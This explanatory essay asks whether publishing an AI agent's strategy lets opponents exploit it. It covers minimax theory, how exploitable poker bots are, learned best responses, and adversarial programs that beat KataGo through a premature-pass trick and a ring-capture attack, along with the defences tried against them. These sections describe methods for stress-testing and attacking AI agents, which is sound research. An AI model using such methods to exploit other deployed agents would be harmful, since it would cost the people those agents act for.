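# Does Publishing an AI Agent's Decision Procedure Let Counterparties Exploit It?

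## What a counterparty can know about an AI agent

An AI agent that trades, negotiates or plays a game for someone uses some procedure to choose its moves, and the other side may learn some or all of that procedure. Since 1928, game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide, has had an exact account of how much this knowledge helps, but only for a narrow class of games. The question now matters in practice because companies are handing buying, selling and pricing to agents that run on large language models. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, expect these agents to deal increasingly with other organisations' agents. One of the failures they list is "policy exploitation", in which one agent finds a flaw in the other and builds its strategy around it.

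A seller might have read a buying agent's instructions. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of language models as negotiators, includes a prompt that such an agent might run on. In the prompt, the model is a buyer with a reservation price, the highest price it would pay rather than walk away. Its payoff is the reservation price minus the price it pays, or zero if there is no deal. It must never accept a price above its reservation price or reveal that price in its messages, and its offers may not fall from one round to the next.

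Suppose the limit is 100 dollars and the seller's reservation price is 60. A deal then creates a surplus of 40 dollars, which the two sides divide by haggling. Once the seller has read the prompt, the order to keep the limit secret no longer protects anything. The seller knows that a price of 99 still leaves the buyer better off than no deal, and that the agent can never go below its last offer.

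From the prompt, this seller learns the buyer's aim and a few rules, but not what the agent will offer first, how fast it will concede, or whether a show of impatience would move it. Those things depend on the language model behind the prompt and partly on chance, since such models usually choose each word at random, with some words more likely than others. So "the seller knows how the agent decides" can mean several different things.

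### Five kinds of disclosure

So far, the seller has mostly read the agent's **goals and limits**, meaning what counts as a good outcome and how far the agent may go to get one. A counterparty (the person or agent on the other side) can learn these from a leaked prompt or by asking. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that bargain for individual users, scripted counterparties probe for the limit directly or invent a pretext for requesting a sensitive fact. An agent's behaviour can also reveal its limit. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) gives the example of Alice, whose agent negotiates a health insurance premium under a private budget of 3,000 dollars. Cryptography stops the insurer from reading the budget, but the agent makes large concessions early and then its offers level off near 3,000 dollars, so a sophisticated insurer can infer the budget.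 Experimenters can also disclose the limit directly. Some prompts in *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) contain the other side's reservation price, and others contain only the range it lies in.

The agent's **policy**, which game theorists call a strategy, is the rule that gives the probability of each action for everything the agent might know. A simple example is "Open at 70, go up by 5 each round, accept anything under 90." A mixed policy leaves something to chance, for example by opening at 70 half the time and at 75 the other half. A counterparty can read the policy if the developer publishes it, or play the agent often enough to count how often it takes each action. If the developer has released the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the counterparty can also download them and run a copy a few thousand times. Knowing a poker player's policy means knowing how that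 player bets with every possible hand, but not which hand the player now holds. Similarly, knowing a buyer's policy doesn't necessarily reveal the buyer's price limit.

A counterparty may also learn the agent's **random draws**, the results of its own coin tosses, such as whether it will open at 70 or at 75 this time. Software commonly computes "random" numbers by a formula from a starting number, the seed, so anyone who gets the seed can work out the draws in advance. An insider can also leak the draws, and an observer may see one after the agent makes it but before the agent acts on it.

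An agent may also change its policy with experience, and the counterparty may know its **learning rule**. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, a doctoral thesis on game-playing programs, calls an algorithm stateful when its choices depend on a memory of earlier play as well as on the present position. A buying agent is stateful, for example, if it opens with a lower offer after every quick deal. A seller who knows this rule can predict the agent's future policies and steer them by dragging out a few deals. Developers publish such rules in papers and documentation, and a patient counterparty can reconstruct them over a long series of games.

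The widest disclosure is the **full source code**, which a counterparty might get through an open-source release, a theft, or an exchange of programs. The counterparty can then run the agent on any sequence of moves and learn both its policy and its learning rule. It can also see whether the agent inspects its counterparty's code and acts on what it finds. The code may not contain the price limit, which the user may supply only when the negotiation starts, or the random draws, if a physical source of randomness generates them during play.

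### A known policy and a known draw

Rock-paper-scissors shows how much two of these disclosures can differ. Suppose the loser of each round gives the winner 1 point, and a tie earns nothing. This game is zero-sum, because one side's gain is the other's loss. The haggling over the 40 dollars is general-sum, because both sides can gain or both can lose. A best response to a given policy is the policy that earns the most against it. Against a player who always plays rock, the best response is to always play paper, which earns 1 point a round.

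Now suppose an agent announces that it plays each move one third of the time. An opponent who answers with rock ties against rock, loses to paper and wins against scissors, each with probability 1/3, for an average of

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 0+\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot(-1)+\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 1=0.$$

Paper and scissors also average zero, as does any mixture of the three, so an opponent who knows the policy perfectly still can't exploit it. If both players use this policy, they are in a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Zero is also the value of the game, the highest average payoff a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does.

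If the opponent instead learns each draw in advance, it plays the winning move, such as paper against rock. The agent then loses 1 point in every round, although its policy is the same as before.

*The Compleat Strategyst*, a primer that the RAND Corporation published in 1954, states this as a rule about security for two players, Blue and Red. Blue must keep the choice for each coming play secret, but can let Red know all of Blue's past actions and the "grand strategy", the book's name for a mixed policy. Using a chance device to make each choice also helps because even Blue does not know the choice in advance. One of the book's games, with less symmetrical numbers, makes it easy to compute how much Blue loses by each disclosure. The figures are what Red pays Blue.

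| | Red 1 | Red 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Blue 1** | 3 | 6 |
| **Blue 2** | 5 | 4 |

If Blue always plays Blue 2 and Red knows it, Red plays Red 2 and Blue gets 4. Blue does better by choosing randomly, playing Blue 1 with probability ¼ and Blue 2 with probability ¾. It then averages ¼ × 3 + ¾ × 5 = 4.5 against Red 1 and ¼ × 6 + ¾ × 4 = 4.5 against Red 2, so Red can't lower Blue's average by knowing the probabilities. But if Red sees each draw before moving, Blue gets 3 a quarter of the time and 4 otherwise. That averages 3.75, which is less than the 4 Blue gets by always playing Blue 2. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) makes the general point that a player whose opponent sees the realised choice has no reason to randomise.

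### The minimax theorem

That Blue can find such a mixture is no accident of the numbers. The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions has one. Write $x$ for the agent's policy, $y$ for the opponent's, both possibly mixed, and $u(x,y)$ for the agent's average payoff. Then

$$\max_{x}\,\min_{y}\,u(x,y)\;=\;\min_{y}\,\max_{x}\,u(x,y)\;=\;v,$$

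where $v$ is the value of the game. On the left the agent goes first: it picks a policy, the opponent sees it and picks the reply that hurts most. On the right the opponent goes first and the agent replies. In words, the agent can secure the same average payoff whether it has to show its policy first or gets to see the opponent's.

The left side is never larger than the right, because seeing the other side's policy cannot hurt a player. Without mixing, there is often a gap between them. In the Blue and Red game, a fixed choice lets Blue secure 4, and a fixed choice by Red can keep Blue from getting more than 5. Von Neumann showed that mixing makes the two sides equal, here at 4.5.

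Publishing an equilibrium policy does not lower the average payoff it guarantees, because a policy that reaches the maximum on the left is already chosen on the assumption that the opponent knows it. Schmid's thesis includes the proof that in two-player zero-sum games these are exactly the policies that make up Nash equilibria. An agent that plays one of them gets at least $v$ on average against any opponent. Secrecy would not raise that average above $v$ against an opponent who also plays an equilibrium policy.

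Disclosure is "free" in that it doesn't lower the agent's guaranteed payoff, but the agent may lose gains it would have made from a counterparty's mistakes. *The Compleat Strategyst* gives the example of a couple, Ray and Dotty, choosing a campsite where two roads meet. Ray picks an east-west road and wants to camp high, while Dotty picks a north-south road and wants to camp low. Ray's best road meets Dotty's four roads at 5, 3, 4 and 4 thousand feet. If Ray announces it, Dotty will choose the junction at 3 thousand feet. If Ray says nothing, Dotty may carelessly choose a road that puts them higher. Ray is guaranteed at least 3 thousand feet either way, but announcing the road can prevent a mistake that would have helped Ray.

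### What the theorem depends on

The guarantee requires two players with directly opposed interests, draws that stay secret, and a policy that is an exact equilibrium.

In a three-player game, a Nash equilibrium still means that no player can gain by changing policy alone, but two opponents who both know the agent's policy may gain by changing theirs together. Schmid adds that such games have no single value. They can have several equilibria, and players who each follow a different one may all do badly, even if each equilibrium is good in itself.

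The loss from a leaked draw depends on the game and can be large even when the leak is partial. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with four targets and two guards. With its payoffs and no leak, the best mixed policy covers two of the targets two thirds of the time each and the other two one third of the time each, and the defender breaks even. If the attacker can see, before each attack, whether one particular target has a guard, a defender who produces the same coverage in one straightforward way loses 4/3 per attack on average. With a policy designed for the leak, the defender loses only 1/3, the best possible result.

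*Adversarial Leakage in Games*, by Alon, Emek and colleagues, gives a more general result for win-or-lose games. If the agent can guarantee winning with probability $q$, an opponent who knows its policy and learns the answer to one well-chosen yes-or-no question about the agent's random draw can reduce that probability to $q^2$ or less. A second question squares the bound again, so an agent that would have won 90 per cent of the time wins at most 81 per cent after one question and at most 66 per cent after two. The paper also identifies large games in which a few such leaks do almost no harm if the opponent must choose the questions before seeing the policy. Knowing the policy gives an opponent no advantage by itself in these win-or-lose games, but it helps the opponent choose which questions to ask.

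Some games do not need secret random draws. Ray's road is the right choice every time, so Ray can announce the choice itself, not just a policy. *The Compleat Strategyst* gives a chance of about one in ten that a four-by-four table of random numbers has a fixed best choice like this. Games like chess, in which players take turns and nothing is hidden, always have an equilibrium policy without randomness.

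An opponent who knows an agent's strategy can exploit it if it falls short of an exact equilibrium. If the rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock 40 per cent of the time and the other two moves 30 per cent each, an informed opponent plays paper every round, wins 40 per cent of rounds, loses 30 per cent, and gains 0.1 points a round on average. The agent's loss is small in this example. Researchers measure this kind of loss in poker and call it exploitability. In very large games they usually have to settle for approximate equilibria, so they need to know how close the approximation is.

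The remaining condition, that the parties' interests are opposed, fails easily. Two traders who pass money back and forth are in a zero-sum game when payoffs are measured in dollars. But *The Compleat Strategyst* points out that a player with limited funds may fear a fair bet of 1,000 far more than a fair bet of 1, although both average zero. Once the payoffs reflect what the players care about, one side's loss will probably no longer equal the other's gain.

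Bargaining does not meet this condition. At a price of 80 dollars, the buyer and seller from the opening case each gain 20 dollars, and without a deal each gets nothing, so their payoffs sum to 40 dollars in one outcome and zero in the other. Either side can threaten an outcome that is bad for both, which is impossible in rock-paper-scissors. A known policy may even help its owner in bargaining, if it amounts to a commitment that the other side has to accept. The buyer can still guarantee itself a payoff of at least zero by refusing every price above 100 dollars, but zero is what it would get without bargaining at all, so the guarantee secures none of the 40-dollar surplus.

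## Measuring how much a known poker strategy can lose

Two-player poker for chips is zero-sum, unlike bargaining. But the versions people play are so large that most poker programs don't play an exact equilibrium. An opponent who knows a program's policy can therefore usually win chips from it, and poker researchers have spent years working out how many.

### The measure and its units

Their measure is exploitability. For an agent's policy $x$, in the notation of the minimax theorem, it is

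$$\varepsilon(x)=v-\min_{y}u(x,y).$$

The last term is the agent's payoff against a best response. Exploitability is how far this payoff falls below what an equilibrium policy guarantees. Because the game is zero-sum, it is also how much a best-responding opponent wins above its own game value. Exploitability is zero for an equilibrium policy and positive for any other. The rock-paper-scissors player who chose rock 40 per cent of the time had an exploitability of 0.1 points a round.

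To find the minimum, the opponent must know all of $x$ but not the agent's cards or random draws. Exploitability is therefore the worst-case loss of a disclosed policy. An opponent who must learn the policy by playing against it will normally win less. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, thought it unlikely that anyone without the complete policy could win the full amount even from the least exploitable bot they measured.

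In two-player poker, one seat is better than the other. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) proved that the dealer has a substantial advantage in that game. Players swap seats after every hand, so the advantages cancel over two hands. Researchers can therefore measure how exploitable a strategy is by averaging the best responder's winnings from the two seats, without knowing the value of either seat. Some papers instead report the sum, called NashConv, which is twice as large for the same strategy.

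Researchers give exploitability in milliblinds per hand. A milliblind is a thousandth of a big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. The other forced bet is half as large. A player who folds every hand loses 1,000 milliblinds when putting in the big blind and 500 when putting in the smaller bet, for an average of 750. Professionals aim to win at least 50 milliblinds per hand.

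### Exact best responses in limit hold'em

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards. Five public cards then appear in stages of three, one, and one, with a round of betting before the first stage and after each stage. A player can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the other's bet, or raise. If nobody folds, the better five-card hand wins. The limit version fixes the size of every bet, which keeps the game small enough to calculate exactly how much a known strategy can lose.

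The calculation starts at the possible endings of a hand and works backwards. At each ending, the responder sees its own cards, the public cards and the betting, but not the agent's cards. It averages its winnings over all the hands the agent might hold, weighting each hand by the probability that the agent's known policy would have brought it to this point. At each of its earlier decisions, the responder chooses the action with the highest value. Where the agent acts or the dealer turns a card, it adds up the values of the branches. The value at the start of the game is what a best response wins.

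Limit hold'em has about $9.17\times10^{17}$ states, so a computer examining three billion a second would need ten years. Johanson and colleagues grouped together states with the same bets and public cards, and handled the 1,326 possible private hands in each group at once. They estimate that this alone made the calculation about 110 times faster, because the program no longer had to look up the same probabilities repeatedly. They also sorted hands by strength and merged situations that differ only in the names of the suits. The remaining work took 76 days of processor time, or a little over a day on 72 processors.

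They then worked with the bots' developers to measure the exploitability of seven entrants in the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The table lists each bot's exploitability and its result against Rockhopper, the top-ranked entrant, both in milliblinds per hand.

| Bot | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
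| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

Rockhopper beat or tied every bot in the table, yet an informed opponent could win more than twice as much from it as from either Hyperborean bot. PULPO lost only 9 milliblinds a hand to Rockhopper and won the competition's other event, in which bots try to win as much as possible from the whole field. But an informed opponent could win up to 399 milliblinds a hand from PULPO, eight times what a professional aims to win.

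Polaris is an even clearer case because it beat human professionals in 2008. Johanson and colleagues measured how much each of the five policies it switched between could lose, and got figures from 227 to 264.

They also found that testing a bot only in a simplified game can hide a rise in its real exploitability. Most bots play an equilibrium of such a game, in which similar hands count as the same hand. The longer the computer worked on the simplified game, the less exploitable the policy became there. In real limit hold'em, its exploitability fell quickly at first and then slowly rose.

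Four years later, Bowling and colleagues announced that limit hold'em was "essentially weakly solved", meaning they had a policy that guarantees almost exactly the value of the game from the first deal. Their program, Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.986 milliblinds per hand, so an opponent who had the complete policy and played perfectly against it would win about one big blind every thousand hands. Its developers could therefore give the policy to any opponent and lose almost nothing by doing so. Computing the policy took over 900 processor-years, and storing it takes 11 terabytes.

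### Local best response in no-limit hold'em

No-limit hold'em has more than $10^{160}$ decision points, compared with about $10^{14}$ in limit hold'em, because a player can bet any number of chips up to everything they have. A game that large cannot be searched in full to find the most a strategy can lose. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) presents a substitute that takes much less computation. It is called local best response, and it is a player that consults the bot's policy and looks one action ahead.

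The first step is to work out what the bot may be holding. At the start of a hand, every pair of cards that the responder can't see is equally likely. Each time the bot acts, the responder updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule. If $P(h)$ is the probability of hand $h$ and $\sigma(a\mid h)$ is the probability that the bot takes action $a$ with that hand, then after seeing $a$ the new probability is

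$$P(h\mid a)=\frac{P(h)\,\sigma(a\mid h)}{\sum_{h'}P(h')\,\sigma(a\mid h')}.$$

Suppose the bot is equally likely to hold a strong or a weak hand, and its policy bets with 90 per cent of strong hands and 30 per cent of weak ones. After a bet, the probability that its hand is strong is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 75 per cent. An ordinary opponent has to guess the two betting rates, but the responder reads them from the policy.

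Next, the responder estimates its chance of winning if both players show their cards at the end. For every way the remaining public cards could fall, it compares its hand with every hand the bot might hold, using the updated probabilities.

It then puts a price on each action, on the assumption that nobody bets again after this action and the bot's reply. Folding is worth zero, since the chips already in the pot are gone. If the responder doesn't have to match an earlier bet, checking (staying in without betting) is worth the pot times the chance of winning. For a bet of size $b$ into a pot of size $p$, let $f$ be the probability that the bot folds and $w$ the responder's chance of winning if the bot calls. The bet is then worth

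$$f\,p+(1-f)\,\bigl[w\,(p+b)-(1-w)\,b\bigr].$$

Take a pot of 100 and a possible bet of 100. The responder wins 40 per cent of the time if it checks, so checking is worth 40. From the policy, it knows that the bot would fold to the bet half the time. The hands that call are the better ones, so the responder's chance of winning against them is only 30 per cent. The value of betting is

$$0.5\cdot100+0.5\cdot(0.3\cdot200-0.7\cdot100)=50-5=45.$$

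So the responder bets. It loses 10 chips on average when the bot calls, so all of its profit comes from the folds. If the bot folded less than about 45 per cent of the time and nothing else changed, checking would be better. A player without access to the policy would have trouble telling whether the bot folds 40 or 50 per cent of the time, and here that difference determines whether to bet or check.

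The assumption that betting stops is usually wrong, but it can't make the bot look more exploitable than it is. The responder plays actual hands against the bot, by the rules and without seeing the bot's cards, so on average it can't win more than the best possible opponent would. Misjudging the value of an action can only reduce its winnings, so they are a lower bound on the bot's exploitability, apart from luck with the cards, which Lisý and Bowling reduced by playing every deal from both sides.

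Local best response was first tested against a player that always calls. With 200 big blinds at stake, the best reply is to wait for the last public card and then bet everything on any hand that is more likely than not to win, which earns about 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response earned only 34 because it bet everything as soon as its chance of winning passed one half, with cards still to come. When it had to wait until the last two betting rounds to bet, it earned 49.

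### Competition bots that lose more than a player who always folds

In matches among the top three bots of the 2016 competition, the winning margin was always under 24 milliblinds a hand. Lisý and Bowling did not test the first-place bot, but they tested the second and third, Slumbot and Act1, whose developers built an interface for the test. They also tested two older Hyperborean bots from the University of Alberta and Full Cards, a bot that never lumps different hands together but plans for only a few bet sizes.

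The table shows how much local best response won from each bot, in milliblinds per hand. The settings differ in which actions it could choose from and in which of the four betting rounds it could choose them. In the other rounds it always checked or called. "Bot's own sizes" are the bet sizes in the bot's simplified game, and the 56 sizes run from a twentieth of the pot to about 95 times the pot, plus an all-in bet.

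| Actions considered | Rounds | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 | Full Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold, call | 1–4 | 1,048 ± 68 | 721 ± 56 | 522 ± 50 | 407 ± 47 | −424 ± 37 |
| Fold, call | 3–4 | 1,006 ± 76 | 608 ± 61 | 496 ± 55 | | |
| Fold, call, bet the pot, bet everything | 3–4 | 4,040 ± 147 | 3,852 ± 141 | 4,020 ± 115 | 2,597 ± 140 | −536 ± 87 |
| Bot's own sizes | 3–4 | 4,743 ± 163 | 4,789 ± 156 | | | −536 ± 87 |
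| 56 sizes | 1–4 | 619 ± 117 | 574 ± 125 | 763 ± 84 | 2,429 ± 134 | 1,607 ± 76 |
| 56 sizes | 3–4 | 5,062 ± 152 | 4,675 ± 152 | 3,763 ± 104 | 3,302 ± 122 | 2,403 ± 87 |

In its worst setting, each competition bot lost more than three big blinds a hand to this opponent. It would have lost only three quarters of a big blind a hand by folding every hand. Even a responder that never bet or raised won at least 0.407 big blinds a hand from the bots.

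Most of the losses come from grouping hands together. The competition bots lost thousands even against pot-sized and all-in bets, which they had nearly always planned for. Full Cards doesn't group hands, but it loses 2,403 when the responder bets amounts it hasn't planned for, because it treats each one as the nearest amount it has planned for.

The table also shows how much local best response can underestimate a strategy's possible losses. It won 619 from Hyperborean 2013 when it could use all 56 bet sizes in every round, but 5,062 when it could use them only in the last two rounds. Having more options never makes a true best response do worse, but local best response used them to bet too early, and the bot folded in pots that would have grown.

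In some settings, local best response failed to detect Full Cards' weakness. When both players could use only the bot's own bet sizes, it lost 536 a hand, while a full best response, which Lisý and Bowling could compute for that restricted game, won 90 a hand.

### DeepStack, and why the match results mislead

*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes a no-limit poker bot that doesn't store a strategy for the whole game. Each time it acts, it solves the next part of the game from the actual cards and bets, using a neural network to estimate the value of the situations beyond that part. Over 44,852 hands against 33 professional players, it won 492 milliblinds a hand, or 486 after a correction for luck.

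Local best response lost to DeepStack in all four settings that Moravčík and colleagues tried, by between 383 and 775 milliblinds a hand. DeepStack did much better than the competition bots, but this does not establish that its exploitability is low, as the Full Cards case shows. Moravčík and colleagues say that finding its flaws may take a more sophisticated search. They also prove that DeepStack's exploitability is at most $k_1\epsilon+k_2/\sqrt{T}$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest error in the network's estimates, $T$ is the number of rounds of computation per move, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the game. But the theorem no longer applies when DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes, which it does to play at human speed.

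Solving the game piece by piece can also create weaknesses that the original policy didn't have. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) shows this with a coin game in which the first player wins 1 if both choose heads, 2 if both choose tails, and nothing otherwise. In equilibrium, each player chooses heads two thirds of the time, and the first player averages 2/3. If the first player reconsiders just before choosing and assumes the opponent is following the equilibrium, heads and tails both look worth 2/3, so the first player may settle on always playing tails. An opponent who knows this plays heads, and the first player gets nothing. DeepStack's method guards against this by tracking what the opponent could have secured with each hand, without assuming that the opponent has played in any particular way.

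Moravčík and colleagues also compare Slumbot with Act1. The two bots finished within 20 milliblinds a hand of each other, which was not a statistically significant difference, yet local best response found Act1 1,300 milliblinds a hand less exploitable. In Lisý and Bowling's table, that gap is about 1,400 when the responder has four actions and about 460 when it has 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds. Both figures are differences between lower bounds, so they don't establish the gap in true exploitability. But the match result did not show that either bot could lose three big blinds a hand.

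In rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium player ties on average with someone who almost always plays rock, so no number of rounds between them will reveal how badly the second player would do against an informed opponent. Competition bots similarly try to play well in general, and few search for their opponent's particular mistakes. A winning record therefore shows how a policy does against opponents who mostly don't know it, which isn't enough to conclude that the policy is safe to disclose.

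*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) gives a related reason to measure exploitability. Tests against fixed opponents can favour agents that profit from those opponents' quirks but are easy to exploit themselves.

### Learned best responses

Local best response depends on a rule of thumb about poker betting, so it doesn't carry over to other games. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) replaces the rule of thumb with learning. When the agent's policy is fixed, the agent can be treated as part of the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning program can practise against it until it finds a way to win. The paper's program also searches ahead, using the agent's policy to estimate which hidden cards the agent might hold.

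In small games, where the answer could be checked, the method came close to it. Against an agent that plays at random in Leduc, a toy version of poker, a responder with a neural network took 86 per cent of the available winnings, and one that stored a separate value for each situation took over 99 per cent. In an ordinary match of Leduc in the same experiments, a near-equilibrium policy beat a badly trained agent but took only 30 per cent of what a best response would have taken.

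In hold'em, against a player that always calls, the learned responder found 69 per cent of the available winnings. Local best response found 99 per cent, because its assumption about the rest of the hand happened to be true. Against a player that acts at random, the learned responder found 99 per cent and local best response found 65 per cent. Either method alone would have badly underestimated how much one of these players could lose.

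A chess experiment by Timbers and colleagues shows why a failed search for a winning strategy proves little. They trained an agent modelled on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, then trained a new responder against saved copies of it. The responder learned to beat a copy from early in training, but not later ones. The later copies were still beatable, since the agent could not beat the chess program Stockfish above level 5 even with its own search switched on. The researchers favour the explanation that the responder started with random moves and never won a game, so it had nothing to learn from.

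In Go, a similar agent was much stronger and beat two established programs every time. The responder still beat it by playing until the board was nearly full, when the agent, predicting a win, agreed to end the game. Human players would have removed the responder's dead stones and given the agent the win, but the computer rules counted those stones, so the agent lost. Giving the agent more search time made the trick harder to find but did not prevent it.

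The Go result also bears on how hard a weakness is to find, which exploitability doesn't measure. A strong chess player with one obscure losing line and a player who always resigns are equally exploitable, since a perfectly informed opponent beats both every time. But anyone can beat the second, while finding the losing line could take a great deal of computing. Timbers and colleagues suggest measuring a player's strength by how much training a responder needs to beat it. Their runs on chess and Go used 68 specialised chips for a day. A hard search is only partly reassuring to a developer considering publication, because one counterparty can pay for it and then share the result.

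### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since used Liar's Poker, a bluffing game from Wall Street trading floors, to compare an agent's record directly with how exploitable it is. Each player holds a hidden row of digits and bids on how often a digit appears across all hands. Bids rise until everyone else challenges the last one. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained an agent called Solly on a small version with three digits per player and tested it against former traders and other longtime players.

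In the two-player game, Solly won 48 of 100 hands against these experts. It won 60 per cent of 1,000 hands against OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 55 per cent of another 1,000 against o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length. Dewey and colleagues then trained a small neural network solely to beat a frozen copy of Solly. The network won 56 per cent of 1,000 hands, a profit of about 12 units per 100 hands.

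In three-player games, Solly won 17 units per 100 hands from two experts, but the standard error was 15, so this could have been luck. A responder trained against two frozen copies of Solly won about 25 units per 100 rounds, far below the 200 it would have won by making a successful bid every round. It learned to do this by practising against the copies for only a million steps, without ever reading Solly's policy.

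Dewey and colleagues call their figures lower bounds on how much the strategy can lose, though a larger network did no better. In the three-player game, each responder worked alone, and two responders trained together might win more.

For full-size no-limit hold'em, the newest measurements have the same limitations as DeepStack's. In *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games*, Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) trained an agent that could choose bets of any size, using one graphics processor for four days. Over 900,000 hands, it was about even with the latest version of Slumbot, winning 13.5 ± 36.7 milliblinds a hand. Local best response lost about 1,620 milliblinds a hand to it.

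The method lost much more here than against DeepStack, but that doesn't mean the new agent is safer. Exploitability can't be negative, so a loss of 1,620 only shows how badly this responder plays against this agent. Kubíček and colleagues also got negative figures in another game, Blotto, where they trained the responders, and they explain that such figures are only lower bounds on exploitability. In their paper on the coin game, published a month earlier, they report exact exploitability for small games and win rates for large ones, such as over 80 per cent in Battleship against an opponent that did no extra computation during play. The developer of an agent that plays full no-limit hold'em can learn from a successful responder that publishing the policy would lead to heavy losses, but has no comparable test to show that publishing it would be safe.

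## What counterparties can learn without disclosure

Counterparties can learn about an unpublished policy by playing against it, as the network trained to beat Solly at Liar's Poker did. Publishing a policy therefore harms its owner only to the extent that counterparties win more with the published policy than they would have won without it.

A rock-paper-scissors player who chooses rock 40 per cent of the time loses an average of 0.1 points a round to an opponent who knows this. An opponent who doesn't know can discover it by counting the player's choices, but it takes about 200 rounds before the excess of rocks is twice the size of a typical chance fluctuation. By then, secrecy has saved the player about 20 points, which is two thirds of what an informed opponent would have won in a 300-round match but only 2 per cent in a 10,000-round match.

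Most agents have weaknesses that are much harder to spot than a tendency to play rock too often in rock-paper-scissors. The best evidence on how long such weaknesses stay hidden comes from Go.

### The attacks on KataGo

KataGo is a free Go program, far stronger than any human, that learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search tries out continuations. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. They could feed any position to KataGo's network and see its output, but they did not use its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of KataGo has this access, which amounts to reading the policy one position at a time.

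When the attacking program searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, much as Timbers and colleagues did with their AlphaZero copy. It trained first against weak early versions of KataGo and then against stronger ones, so it had some wins to learn from, unlike the chess responder that never won a game.

The first attack led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under computer scoring rules. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search. Training the attack took 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the attack lost all 1,000 games.

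So they trained a new attacker against the repaired program. This one lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo often rates its own chance of winning above 99 per cent until just before the capture. The attack also works on the original program, without the repair:

| KataGo's search steps per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
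| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 search steps, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million steps take over an hour per move on a good home computer, so extra search is not a practical defence. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent as much computing power as training KataGo, and the attacker loses to human amateurs.

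Although KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals used it to study their games, nobody had exploited either weakness, as far as Wang and colleagues know, until a program found both through a systematic search.

Once the ring attack was known, using it required no special access. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games, then played a top KataGo bot online without computer help and won more than 90 per cent of the time. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would let a human professional beat anyone. Other people have used the attack against FineArt, a closed program from the Chinese company Tencent. Keeping FineArt closed didn't protect it, because it shared a weakness with KataGo, which anyone could download.

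### Defences, and the position in 2026

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 search steps. Wang and colleagues then gave the attacker about 50 per cent more training, and it won 47 per cent of games against KataGo with 4,096 steps.

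In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence on later networks, along with two others. One was a nine-round arms race in which an attacker and a copy of KataGo took turns training against each other. The other was a new Go program built on a transformer, the type of network behind language models, in case KataGo's older type of network caused the vulnerability. They trained new attackers against each defence.

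| Defence | Search steps per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on attack positions, network of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on attack positions, network of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four attackers used some version of the ring. A fifth exploited a different flaw in the December 2023 network, getting it to give away two stones for nothing. This attacker won 91 per cent of games when KataGo had 512 search steps, but did much worse when KataGo searched more deeply.

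The defences did make attacks harder. One attacker trained from an early starting point beat the arms-race program 81 per cent of the time at 512 steps but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing. In their arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them. An opponent who knows only an old attack will therefore probably lose to an updated program, but one who can practise against the update will probably find a new attack. Releasing each update in full lets every opponent start practising immediately.

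The latest network in those tests is from May 2024, and the more recent evidence is thinner. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one, according to the Korean journalist 강 (2026) in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. The conditions favoured Shin. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, states that he started two stones ahead and had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. The report describes Shin winning the second game by protecting his initial lead and doesn't mention a trick.

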